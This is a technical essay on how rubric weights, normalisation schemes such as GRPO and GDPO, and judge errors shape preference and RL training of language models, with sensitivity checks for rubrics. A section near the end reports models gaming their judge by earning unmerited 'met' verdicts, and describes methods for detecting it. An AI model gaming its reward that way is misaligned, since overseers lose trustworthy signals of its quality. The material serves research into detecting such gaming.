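Direct preference optimization learns from pairs labeled "chosen" and "rejected". Let m measure, on a log scale, how far training has raised the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. The loss for a pair is

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−m)))

which falls as m grows. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of m, so the same pair now pushes the model the other way. If a share q of otherwise similar pairs have swapped labels, the average loss is lowest when

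1 / (1 + e^(−m)) = 1 − q

If no pairs are swapped, increasing m always lowers the loss. When the criteria are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y rank 20% of pairs differently. With that share swapped, m settles at a value that gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the better kind of response. At 50% the model learns nothing from these pairs, and above 50% it learns to prefer the worse kind.

But a wrong weight swaps labels systematically, not at random. If a rubric undervalues correctness, the swapped pairs are those in which the wrong answer outscores the right one because it has a source, a caveat or a polite tone. Among these pairs q may be close to 1, even if they make up only a few percent of the dataset. The model then learns to favor these features over correctness.

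A dataset's overall accuracy can hide such a pattern. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that rewording a rubric without changing what its criteria were meant to test left judges' benchmark performance intact but cut their accuracy in other target domains by up to 27.9%. The shifts had a consistent direction. Those reversals came from changed verdicts rather than changed weights, but they would enter a preference dataset in the same way.

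Labels can also improve one property of a model at the expense of another. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* tests Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after preference training on labels from a conventional reward model, which returns one number per response and no verdicts. Training raised Qwen's score for following formatting constraints from 60.0 to 62.7 but lowered its score for content constraints from 60.0 to 52.8.

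### A reversed pair in GRPO

In GRPO, a reversal can change the sign of the training signal. Suppose responses A, B and C from the five-criterion rubric form a rollout group:

| Response | Written points | Advantage | Equal points | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, no source) | 6 | −0.27 | 2 | −1.41 |
| B (wrong, polite) | 5 | −1.07 | 3 | +0.71 |
| C (correct, with source) | 8 | +1.34 | 3 | +0.71 |

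Training discourages the wrong answer most when the rubric uses the written points, but with equal points it reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the best one and discourages A most.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify a small lead. If the group held only A and B, their advantages would be +1 and −1 under the written points, and −1 and +1 under equal points. A lead of ten points would also give +1 and −1. In a larger group, the standard deviation usually depends mostly on the other responses, so swapping two close scores changes their advantages less. But if all the responses have similar scores, a difference of one point can decide which of them training reinforces.

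### Errors among the best responses

Reversals between good responses cost more than reversals between bad ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive this from the usual objective of reinforcement learning, which maximises reward while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. The best possible policy under that objective is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

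where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Because the reward sits in an exponent, most of the added probability goes to the responses with the highest scores. Any mistake about which responses belong there gets most of the added probability too.

To compare mistakes of different kinds, they assume that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the faulty reward only rearranges the order. Every rearrangement then moves the model equally far from its starting point. If g(u) is the true quality of a response that receives reward u, the trained model's average quality is

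∫ g(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du, with both integrals from 0 to 1

This number is also the trained model's win rate, the chance that one of its responses beats one from the original model. Putting values into the formula gives:

| Responses whose order the reward reverses | Win rate, β = 0.2 | Win rate, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| The worst half | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| The best tenth | 0.80 | 0.92 |
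| The best half | 0.63 | 0.52 |

A smaller β means stronger optimisation. Reversing the order of the worst half of responses does almost no harm, whereas reversing the best half makes the model worse as optimisation gets stronger. When optimisation is weak, confusing the 90th percentile with the very best does little damage, so the theorem matters mostly when optimisation is strong. It also assumes that responses of equal quality get equal rewards, which a rubric doesn't guarantee.

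The result matters for weights because the best responses to a prompt rarely dominate one another, so their order depends on the weights. Changing the weights is therefore most likely to cause reversals among the best responses, where training is most sensitive to them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by refining rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, then compared the two highest-scoring responses from a pool and added or changed criteria to tell them apart. For one medical question, it separated two tied responses with a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to judge the final models, so that different preferences between the rubric writer and the judge couldn't explain the results.

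The initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 66.2% of pairs from a weak base model, but on only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so the 40.3% reflects pairs the rubrics scored equally as well as pairs they reversed. Refining the rubrics with four pairs of strong responses raised agreement on strong responses to 49.2%. In health, a model trained on the initial rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons with a stronger model, and one trained on the refined rubrics won 31.4%. Drawing the pairs from a more varied pool raised the win rate to 34.4%, although agreement on strong responses was slightly lower, at 47.9%, so accuracy on strong responses doesn't fully explain the win rate. In longer runs, models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained on the most refined rubrics kept improving for much longer.

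### How competitors regain their influence

GRPO, as usually applied to rubrics, adds up each response's points and then normalises the totals within the group, which preserves their order. A newer method normalises the points before adding them, so the other responses in the group can affect which of two responses ranks higher.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that normalising the total reward discards information. Their example has two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. (These figures use the sample standard deviation; the population version would give ±1.) The advantages are the same if the second response earns both rewards, though it has achieved twice as much. GDPO instead normalises each reward separately within the group and adds the results, so the advantages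 in this second case are ±1.41. It then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch to keep their size steady.

Liu and colleagues also give a case with three responses that each earn exactly one of two rewards. Each response's two normalised rewards are then equal and opposite, so they cancel, and GDPO would find no differences among the responses, contrary to the paper's claim.

In larger groups, GDPO separates responses with equal totals, and which one scores higher can depend on another response in the group. The example below has two equally weighted criteria and four responses. A meets only the first criterion, B meets only the second, and E meets neither. The table shows the sum of normalised verdicts when the fourth response, D, meets only the second criterion and when it meets only the first.

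| Response | Verdicts | D meets the second | D meets the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| D | varies | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| E | 0, 0 | −1.58 | −1.58 |

A is above B in the first group and below it in the second, though only D has changed. GRPO on the summed reward would give A and B equal advantages in both groups. As in Belton and Gear's example, the cause is a divisor that depends on the other options. If a share p of the group meets a yes-or-no criterion, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and its effective weight in the group is

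written weight / √(p(1 − p))

The divisor is largest when half the group meets the criterion, so GDPO gives extra weight to criteria that almost all or almost none of the responses meet.

This can reverse the ranking given by the written points as well as break ties. Suppose a rollout group of 16 contains the correct answer A and the wrong answer B from the five-criterion rubric. Half the group meets each criterion except the caveat, which only B includes. The caveat's weight grows by a factor of 2.07 relative to the other criteria, from 2 points to 4.1, so B now leads A by 7.1 to 6.

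The group size limits how much GDPO can change one criterion's weight relative to another's. With an even number of responses, n, the largest possible factor is n / (2√(n − 1)), or 1.15 for 4 responses, 1.51 for 8 and 2.07 for 16. The leading response is guaranteed to stay ahead if the ratio of the points only it earns to the points only its rival earns is greater than that factor. A's ratio over B is 6/5, which guarantees its lead only in the group of 4. C's ratio over B is 6/3, which is enough in a group of 8 but not in one of 16. If one response earns every point another earns and more, GDPO never reverses their order, because every criterion that separates them keeps a positive weight.

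### Is the lost information worth keeping?

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, extend the objection in GDPO to rewards that can take any value. They prove that if training normalises the sum, two responses with the same total are indistinguishable however they earned it, which they regard as a defect. But if a rubric's author chose the points as exchange rates between criteria, two responses with the same total are supposed to be equally good. Separating them according to the other responses in the group overrides that choice.

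The case for GDPO is stronger when nobody chose the relative weights of the rewards carefully. In one experiment in *GDPO*, the reward for correct tool calls ranged from −3 to 3 and the reward for correct format from 0 to 1. When the two were added, correctness could change the total by six times as much as format could, perhaps only because of how someone had set the scales. Normalising each reward removes this effect, but makes the weights depend instead on which responses happen to be in the group.

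Results favour GDPO overall. On tool calling, averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and got the format right 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation also distinguishes one reward from two, but models trained that way never learned the format. In mathematics, where models were rewarded for correct answers and for staying under a length limit, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one. It produced fewer overlong answers in all 15.

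Those rewards came from programs, and there were only two or three of them. Ye and colleagues applied the same normalisation to image captioning, with model-graded scores for accuracy, coverage and language. Their 3-billion-parameter model improved from 43.3 to 50.8 on a caption correctness benchmark and from 70.0 to 75.0 on a usefulness benchmark. They report that GDPO's normalisation did better than GRPO's, but these improvements also include the effects of their new rewards and length rule.

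### Weights that follow the group

Other methods adjust the weights in the opposite direction. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces POW3R, which keeps human weights as the standard for evaluation but shifts the training signal towards criteria the current model can learn from. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) tests POW3R, which it describes as rescaling the human weights by how much the verdicts differ across the group, and DIVA, which weights each criterion by the variance of its scores.

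The reasoning is that a criterion teaches nothing if every response meets it or none does. In their own training groups, between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict on every response. In a plain weighted sum, though, such a criterion already has no effect on the order. Variance weights also change the influence of the criteria that do separate responses:

| Responses in a group of 16 that meet the criterion | Relative weight under GDPO | Relative weight under variance weighting |
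|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 or 12 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| 2 or 14 | 1.51 | 0.44 |
| 1 or 15 | 2.07 | 0.23 |

In the four-response example, variance weights put B above A when D meets the second criterion and A above B when D meets the first. GDPO gives the opposite order in both cases. The rubric's author said nothing about importance that would justify either order. If 15 of 16 responses are correct, variance weighting cuts the weight of correctness from 5 points to about 1.2, and the one wrong answer can make up those 1.2 points by including a caveat. GDPO would raise the weight of correctness to 10.3 points in the same group, but it would also raise the weight of a trivial rule that 15 responses followed by the same factor.

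### Clipping the judge's scores

Fan and colleagues' analysis of reward gain showed that a judge's strongest scores can outweigh several weaker ones. They limit those scores instead of adjusting the weights. Their method, Dual-Center Clipping, pools and sorts the scores for every response and criterion in a rollout group. It tries every way of splitting the sorted scores into a low cluster and a high cluster, and keeps the split in which scores lie closest to their own cluster's median. It then raises any score below the low cluster's median to that median, lowers any score above the high cluster's median to that median, and leaves the rest unchanged before taking the weighted average.

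For example, the judge might score an unmet criterion −10, with gains of 33, 15 and 12 for the three criteria, as in the earlier example.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total | Total after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets two criteria | −10 | 5 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Meets one criterion | 23 | −10 | −10 | 3 | −15 |

The best split separates the three scores of −10 from 2, 5 and 23, so the two groups' medians are −10 and 5. Clipping lowers the 23 to 5, and the response that meets two criteria moves ahead.

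The limits are computed from the group, so adding a response can change how the others rank here too. If the new response scores 23, 25 and 24, the best split puts 2 and 5 in the low cluster, and the upper limit rises to 23.5. Clipping then leaves the 23 unchanged, so the response that meets one criterion again ranks above the one that meets two. Clipping can't put a response below one it dominates, although it can make them tie. It has no effect on yes-or-no verdicts, since the medians are then 0 and 1.

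Clipping the scores led to much larger gains from training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts that each had 31 or 32 criteria, using three random seeds per method. Before this training, the model scored 43.32 on WritingBench, which a separate critic model grades from 10 to 100. Training on raw scores raised this to 45.83, on the judge's probabilities to 48.53, and on clipped scores to 52.24. Standard deviations across seeds were below 0.5, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

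Fewer reversals may account for only part of that gain. With the judge used in training, clipping raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 96.88% to 97.02% on one dataset and from 93.41% to 93.96% on another. GRPO also uses the size of the gaps between scores, and a single extreme score can stretch a group's scale so much that the other differences have little effect. The experiment covers one base model and doesn't compare clipping with training on yes-or-no verdicts.

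### Rubric Response Theory

Yazdani and colleagues abandon the weighted sum. Their Rubric Response Theory borrows from the statistics of exams, where a pupil's answers are evidence of an underlying ability. Here the verdicts on a response are evidence of its quality, z. Each criterion has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which measures how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. The chance that a response meets the criterion is

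Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts a and b from the prompt and the criterion's wording. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts together, given a prior assumption that quality is normally distributed around zero.

Meeting one more criterion always raises this reward if the other verdicts stay the same, so the method respects dominance. It can still reorder pairs in which each response meets a criterion the other fails, because a verdict's influence depends on the rest of the rubric. Suppose two criteria have discriminations of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 2, and the prior has a variance of 1. A response that meets only the harder criterion gets 0.62, and one that meets only the easier criterion gets 0.43. If the difficulties are −2 and 0 instead, the order reverses. The first response gets −0.62 and the second gets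 −0.43, because failing a very easy criterion is strong evidence of poor quality.

The points written in the rubric aren't used in the calculation, so correctness and tone have the same influence if they have the same difficulty and discrimination. The model also treats all criteria as measures of one underlying quality, which fits badly when a rubric contains deliberate trade-offs, such as completeness against brevity. While the network's predictions are fixed, a response's reward depends only on its own verdicts. Competing responses affect rewards only later, because training on each group changes the network's predictions for later groups.

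Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with each kind of reward, then scored the resulting models by the original written points, averaged over four datasets:

| Reward used in training | Share of written points earned |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 70.0% |
| DIVA | 73.1% |
| Weighted sum of written points | 73.8% |
| POW3R | 74.7% |
| Rubric Response Theory | 75.5% |

Training directly on the written points didn't produce the highest score on those points. A reward that reorders some pairs of responses can train a model better, perhaps because it breaks ties and draws more information from each group. This result is the best evidence here against treating every departure from the written order as harmful.

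The evidence is thin, however. Rubric Response Theory's 1.7-point lead over the weighted sum comes from one training run per condition, and the published confidence intervals cover variation between prompts, not between runs. On two other base models, the percentage of criteria met was 0.2 points lower than with the weighted sum in one case and 0.1 points higher in the other. There is stronger evidence that the method works with fewer criteria. When only half of them were judged, chosen for how informative they were likely to be, the model trained about as well as it did on the weighted sum of all the criteria.

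### Do better weights train better models?

Yang and colleagues tested weights in training most directly, using the weights from their pairwise comparisons of criteria in a GRPO reward. The table compares these weights with equal weights on BiGGen Bench, which grades a range of abilities, and on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which report win rates adjusted for length and style, respectively.

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Equal weights | Importance weights |
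|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, BiGGen Bench | 59.2 | 61.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval | 16.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Arena-Hard | 27.6 | 28.6 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BiGGen Bench | 69.0 | 71.8 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 30.1 | 33.8 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | 53.4 | 56.9 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, BiGGen Bench | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 42.1 | 43.7 | 46.4 |
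| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 72.3 | 74.2 | 75.2 |

Importance weights beat equal weights in all nine rows, by 1.0 to 4.5 points. The paper's headline gain of 40.87% is relative to the untrained 3B model on AlpacaEval, not to equal weights. The results have no error ranges, and importance weights did slightly worse on BiGGen Bench with the 3B model than a simpler method that averages several sets of weights proposed directly by a language model. Still, the consistent gains across three models suggest that sensible weights help.

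Pan and colleagues offer weaker support for their reliability weights. They show one science question for each of two trained models, and in both cases only the version trained with reliability weights chose the right answer. Two selected questions can illustrate a result, but they aren't enough evidence to establish it.

Changing a weight doesn't always change behaviour, as Liu and colleagues found when they tried to reduce the effect of a length limit on a mathematics model. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on the length limit from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the first two reductions moved the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 points, and only 0.25 clearly increased it. With any weight below 1, a correct long answer scores higher than a wrong short one, so lowering the weight from 0.75 to 0.25 changes the gaps between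 scores but not their order. Meeting the length limit was also much easier than solving the problems, and the model did so within about 100 steps whatever else happened.

Changing the rule so that only correct answers could earn the length reward worked better. Accuracy on AIME under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. A rubric could treat correctness the same way, so that no number of minor merits could make up for a wrong answer.

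### Reweighting doesn't stop a model from gaming its judge

A model can also raise its score by learning what its judge mistakes for quality. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a story-writing model on a fixed rubric. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its original version did not consistently improve.

Changing the weights did little to fix a similar problem in medicine. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, models trained on a weighted sum ended far below the untrained model under either set of weights. Reweighting is a limited defence because a response that gets a "met" verdict on every criterion, deserved or not, equals or dominates every other response on the recorded verdicts. No positive weights can put an honest response ahead of it. If the judge is fooled on only some criteria, lowering their weights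 helps, but someone has to know which ones.

Two papers describe ways to find out. *MetaRubric* (2026) removes the evidence that a criterion requires from a response and checks whether the judge still gives credit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family regrade responses every 20 training steps, and records how often the training judge marks a criterion as met when the stronger one doesn't. If this rate rises during training, it suggests that the model is learning to get credit from the training judge without meeting the criteria, whereas a steady rate may only mean that one judge is more lenient.

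Motwani and colleagues change the weights during training so that the model's objective keeps changing. They start with one criterion and add another every 100 steps. The newest gets half the total weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so the first criterion's weight falls from 1 to 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/6. On their fiction benchmark, the resulting model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric. Human readers preferred it to the original 70.5% of the time.

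Their method also replaces absolute scores with comparisons between responses, so the improvement isn't due to reweighting alone. A response's reward on each criterion is the share of the group it beats. Summing those shares across criteria is a weighted Borda count, in which adding a third response can reverse the order of two others.

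## Which sensitivity analyses should come before training?

A developer who has stored the verdict on every criterion can work out most effects of changing a rubric before calling the judge again. The checks that take the least compute should come first, because they show which pairs and verdicts are worth running the more intensive ones on.

Sensitivity analysis, the study of how far a result depends on its inputs, is routine in decision analysis. *Sensitivity analysis approaches in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Więckowski and Sałabun, 2023) reviews 250 studies that used it. Those methods were built for choosing among a set of options, not for labeling thousands of training pairs. The main calculations below are established, but their order, the thresholds and the rules for unstable pairs are suggestions. No study discussed so far has trained one model on pairs filtered this way and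 another on unfiltered pairs.

### Start with the rubric

A rubric's author can find some faults in the weights before grading any responses, but not by reading the criteria. Aich and colleagues took 35 rubrics and moved weight away from the criteria that their simulated experts considered essential, leaving the text unchanged. Only one of their 17 measures of rubric quality changed, because the other 16 don't use the weights. Asking a model to inspect the rubric isn't reliable either. Given a mixture of sound rubrics and rubrics with faulty criteria, Claude Opus 4.8 classified 57% correctly and recognised only 18% of the sound ones.

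Aich and colleagues propose a measure called failure score retention. It is the share of the score that a response keeps after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others:

retention = 1 − (points for the failed criterion / points available)

A criterion is essential if more than half the panel votes for it. The rubric's overall figure is the highest retention among the essential criteria, so it comes from the essential criterion with the fewest points. If a panel considers correctness and source essential in the five-criterion rubric, a wrong answer that meets every other criterion keeps 6/11 of the score, or 0.55, and a response that lacks only a source keeps 9/11, or 0.82. The rubric's overall figure is therefore 0.82.

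The maximum retention across essential criteria can mislead, because it can fall, which is supposed to be an improvement, even when the rubric penalizes a wrong answer less. If the rubric author cuts correctness from 5 points to 2, the total available falls to 8 points and the maximum retention falls from 0.82 to 0.75, but a wrong answer now keeps 0.75 of the score instead of 0.55. It is safer to print the retention for each essential criterion and decide whether a response that fails it deserves that score.

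The total weight on essential criteria is also easier to interpret. As Aich and colleagues moved more weight away from the essential criteria, their share of the weight fell from 72% to 8%, while average retention rose only from 0.956 to 0.996. That share averaged 84% in the study's 60 human-written rubrics. Both measures depend on the panel, and Aich and colleagues didn't test them on rubrics with penalties or pass-or-fail conditions.

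### Checks on stored verdicts

The next six checks need no new judge calls.

| Check | Input | Output | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the pairs | Verdicts, order of importance | Pairs that are dominated, settled by the order, or weight-dependent | Negligible | Treats every verdict as correct |
| Find the smallest reversing change | Verdicts, points | The error in the weights that each pair can tolerate | Negligible | Changing one weight at a time misses joint errors |
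| Sample weights | Verdicts, a distribution of weights | The share of weightings that keep each order | Seconds for a rollout group | Depends on the distribution |
| Drop each criterion | Verdicts, points | Pairs that depend on a single criterion | One recount per criterion | Can't reveal a criterion that nobody wrote |
| Merge or duplicate overlapping criteria | Verdicts, a list of overlaps | Pairs that depend on double counting | An author's time | A real split needs new verdicts |
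| Change the scoring rule | Verdicts, other acceptable rules | Pairs that depend on the rule | One recount per rule | Doesn't show which rule is right |

Sorting the pairs comes first because it can remove many of them from the later checks. C dominates A, the order of importance puts C above B, and whether A beats B depends on the weights. Under the coin-toss model used earlier, a rollout group of 16 responses graded on twelve criteria has 120 pairs. One response would dominate the other in about 7 of them, the order of importance would settle about 67 more, and the remaining 46 or so would depend on the weights.

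### The most critical criterion

For a weight-dependent pair, the best-known way of finding the smallest reversing change comes from Triantaphyllou and Sanchez (1997), in *A sensitivity analysis approach for some deterministic multi-criteria decision-making methods*. For each criterion, the analyst calculates the change in weight that would make two options tie:

change = (leader's score − rival's score) / (leader's verdict − rival's verdict)

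Subtracting this amount from the weight closes the gap, provided the weight doesn't become negative. The most critical criterion is the one whose weight needs the smallest change. BPMSG's *Sensitivity Analysis in AHP*, a guide to one free implementation, distinguishes the smallest change that displaces the top option from the smallest that reverses the order of any pair.

The most critical criterion is not always the one with the most weight. *Selection of discrete multiple criteria decision making methods* (Haddad and Sanders, 2018) applies the method to six Coast Guard officers rated on six criteria. Two officers have scores that both round to 0.169, and cutting the weight on interpersonal relations by 6.3% swaps them. No smaller percentage change to any one weight alters the ranking, so interpersonal relations is the most critical criterion, even though performance of duties has more weight.

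With yes-or-no verdicts, the method is less informative about a single pair. Any one weight that separates the two responses would have to move by the same amount to reverse their order, so the smallest percentage change is always to the heaviest of those weights, which for A over B is correctness. It is more useful to count, for each weight, how many pairs in the whole dataset would reverse if it moved by, say, a quarter. The author can then spend time on the weights that decide the most labels.

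These calculations don't require simulation. In *Weight stability intervals for multi-criteria decision analysis using the weighted sum model*, O'Shea, Deeney and colleagues (2026) derive exact ranges for each weight and identify the most sensitive weights by how far each can rise and fall. Single-weight ranges still overstate stability, so the developer should also record √(P/N), each pair's limit on simultaneous errors in all the weights.

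The same approach works for verdicts. In BPMSG's example of choosing a house, House C's rating for financing would have to rise from 27.9% to 48.3% for House C to change places with House B. For a rubric, the equivalent is flipping one verdict at a time. Of the 15 verdicts on A, B and C, only the three on correctness can reverse the order of a pair when flipped alone. If the judge was wrong to pass C on correctness, C falls from 8 points to 3 and loses to A, which it had dominated.

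### Sampling the weights

Sampling shows how often a ranking stays the same when all the weights vary together. *Simulation Techniques for the Sensitivity Analysis of Multicriteria Decision-Models* (Butler et al., 1997) introduced one such simulation. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduced another family of methods, stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA). It was designed for groups whose members can't or won't state their preferences, so the analyst explores the whole range of possible weights and records which ones would put each option first.

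Suppose first that all weightings are equally likely. A beats B when correctness and structure together outweigh source, caveat and tone, which happens in 5/16 of cases (31%). This assumption doesn't use the rubric's points, so tone is as likely as correctness to have the most weight.

The developer can use the points by drawing weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for positive numbers that add up to 1, with one parameter for each criterion. The average weights are proportional to the parameters, and larger parameters keep the draws closer to that average. If the parameters equal the written points, correctness gets 45% of the weight on average, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

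For a pair with yes-or-no verdicts and whole-number points, the answer needs no simulation. The chance that the leader stays ahead equals the chance of getting at most P − 1 heads in P + N − 1 tosses of a fair coin, where P and N are again the points that only the leader and only the rival earn. For A over B, that means at most 5 heads in 10 tosses:

(1 + 10 + 45 + 120 + 210 + 252) / 1,024 = 62%

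For C over B, it means at most 5 heads in 8 tosses, which has a probability of 219/256, or 86%. The same rule applies when all weightings are equally likely, with every criterion counted as one point.

| Weights drawn from | A beats B | C beats B |
|---|---|---|
| All weightings, equally likely | 31% | 50% |
| Only weightings that respect the listed order of importance, equally likely | 62.5% | 100% |
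| Dirichlet, parameters equal to the points | 62% | 86% |
| Dirichlet, parameters ten times the points | 83% | over 99.9% |

C beats A in every row because it dominates A.

*SMAA-2*, a later version of the method, records how often each option takes each rank, not just the first. With parameters equal to the points, A never comes first, while B comes first in 14% of draws, second in 23% and last in 62%.

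Lahdelma and colleagues also calculate a central weight vector, which is the average of all the weightings that put an option first. When all weightings are equally likely, B comes first half the time, which makes it look as good a choice as C. But B's central weights are 27.5% each for caveat and tone, 20% for source, and 12.5% each for correctness and structure. A rubric author who sees that tone averages more than twice the weight of correctness when B wins can reject those weights without defending an exact alternative.

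When the scores on the criteria are uncertain, SMAA also produces a confidence factor. A developer could adapt this by fixing the weights at their central values, flipping verdicts at the judge's known error rates, and counting how often the response stays first.

For longer rubrics with graded verdicts, simulation is easier than exact calculation. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of any percentage is at most half a percentage point. Free software by van Valkenhoef calculates the shares and central weights, and a companion package draws weights under constraints such as a known order of importance.

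### Dropping, merging and changing the rule

Dropping each criterion in turn is most useful when done across a whole dataset. If removing "gives a source" swaps a tenth of the labels, someone should confirm that the judge can verify sources.

To check for overlap, the developer first needs a list of criteria pairs that might measure the same thing. Aich and colleagues flag pairs whose wording has a similarity of at least 0.8, and correlated verdicts can provide others. Neither proves that two criteria measure the same thing. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the example of two measures of business technology: the percentage of firms that use the internet and the percentage that have a website. Their correlation was 0.88, but they might still describe different aspects of adoption, so the handbook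 recommends examining what the indicators measure as well as their correlation.

The rule for merging criteria can also change the ranking. Suppose the author replaces source and caveat with one 2-point criterion called "evidence". If a response needs both to earn the points, C gets nothing for its source and ties with A at 6 points, although it dominated A before. With half credit, C leads by 7 to 6. The developer can compute both versions from stored verdicts.

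Changing the scoring rule can reverse a ranking even when the weights stay the same. *Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues, 1998) compares two options on criteria weighted 0.20, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.25. The first scores 25, 20, 15 and 30, and the second 10, 30, 20 and 30. The second wins on the weighted sum, by 22.0 to 21.5. Raising each score to the power of its weight and multiplying the results puts the first ahead, by a ratio of 1.007. In the Coast Guard example, the officer who ranks first under AHP ranks third under PROMETHEE II.

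Haddad and Sanders respond to such conflicts by recommending the method whose ranking is hardest to overturn. That rule is doubtful for a rubric, because a method can be stable by ignoring a criterion that matters. The rubric's author should instead choose a scoring rule for the trade-offs it allows. Calculation alone won't settle the choice. Triantaphyllou and colleagues recall an experiment in which researchers used four methods to choose the best of the four, and one method ranked another first.

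Yes-or-no verdicts rule out multiplication, for the reason given earlier. The OECD handbook also describes a rule that compares two options by adding up the weights of the criteria on which each does better and splitting the weight of any ties. This rule is redundant with yes-or-no verdicts because it orders any two responses the same way as the weighted sum.

The alternative most worth testing is a gate, a condition that no number of other merits can offset. If no wrong answer may outrank a correct one, A beats B whatever the weights, so a gate can settle a pair whose order depends on the weights when scores are summed. But it also lets a single verdict decide the ranking, and a strict gate can erase useful differences. In BankerToolBench, bankers confirmed that failing any critical criterion would make work unacceptable to share with clients. Lau and colleagues report that GPT-5.4, the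 top model, passed all the critical criteria on only 2% of tasks, and no other model exceeded 1%. A gate on those criteria would leave almost every response tied at the bottom. In ReFigBench, Fan and colleagues use a milder version, capping a slide's score at 50 out of 100 if one picture covers at least 85% of it and there are few editable objects.

### Going back to the judge

Three further checks test the verdicts themselves, and each requires another round of grading.

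| Check | Input | Output | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same prompt | Responses, original prompt | Verdicts that change by chance | One grading per repeat | Reproduces the judge's consistent mistakes |
| Reorder the criteria or score options | Responses, shuffled prompts | Verdicts that depend on position | One grading per order | Doesn't test the wording |
| Add or remove a criterion in the prompt | Responses, altered prompts | Verdicts that depend on neighbouring criteria | One grading per version | Irrelevant if each criterion has its own call |

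Repetition should come first because it provides a baseline. If 3% of verdicts change when the prompt is identical and 8% change when the criteria are shuffled, the order accounts for about 5 percentage points. The same baseline applies to the third check. To isolate the effect of a neighbouring criterion, the developer can add one worth zero points and look only at the verdicts on the others. Any change in the totals beyond the baseline then comes from the judge, not the arithmetic.

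These checks are expensive at scale. With one call per criterion, a full pass over 16 responses and 12 criteria takes 192 calls per prompt. Fan and colleagues had judges from two model families each score 10,000 slides three times, or 60,000 gradings. A developer can save money by measuring the rates on a random sample of prompts, then regrading only the verdicts that could reverse a pair on their own. For A, B and C, that means regrading 3 verdicts instead of 15.

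A judge can give consistent verdicts across repeated runs and still be wrong. Lau and colleagues found that repeated runs of their judge varied by only 0.4%, but the judge disagreed with the bankers' final verdicts on nearly 12% of the criteria. Once the baseline is known, shuffled prompts are a better use of additional calls than identical ones, because they also reduce position bias.

### Varying everything at once

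Checks that change one thing at a time can miss the effects of combined changes. The OECD handbook therefore recommends a single simulation that varies every uncertain choice together. Its example is the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators. In each run, the computer randomly chose how to put the indicators on a common scale, whether to drop one of them, which aggregation rule and weighting method to use, and which of 20 experts' weights to apply. On average, the 23 countries moved almost three places from their published ranks.

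The handbook then uses Sobol' indices to measure how much each choice contributes to the variation. The first-order index is the share of the variance in the result that would disappear, on average, if one choice were fixed. The total index also includes that choice's interactions with the others.

| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rule | 0.245 | 0.425 |
| Dropping an indicator | 0.148 | 0.435 |
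| Expert | 0.068 | 0.402 |
| Weighting method | 0.038 | 0.327 |
| Common scale | 0.000 | 0.008 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.499, so about half of the variation came from interactions. The aggregation rule had the largest effect on its own. With equal weights in both cases, South Korea ranked 5th under a weighted sum and 16th under a geometric mean, which low scores pull down more. When the analysts fixed the rule as a weighted sum, the ranking became much more stable.

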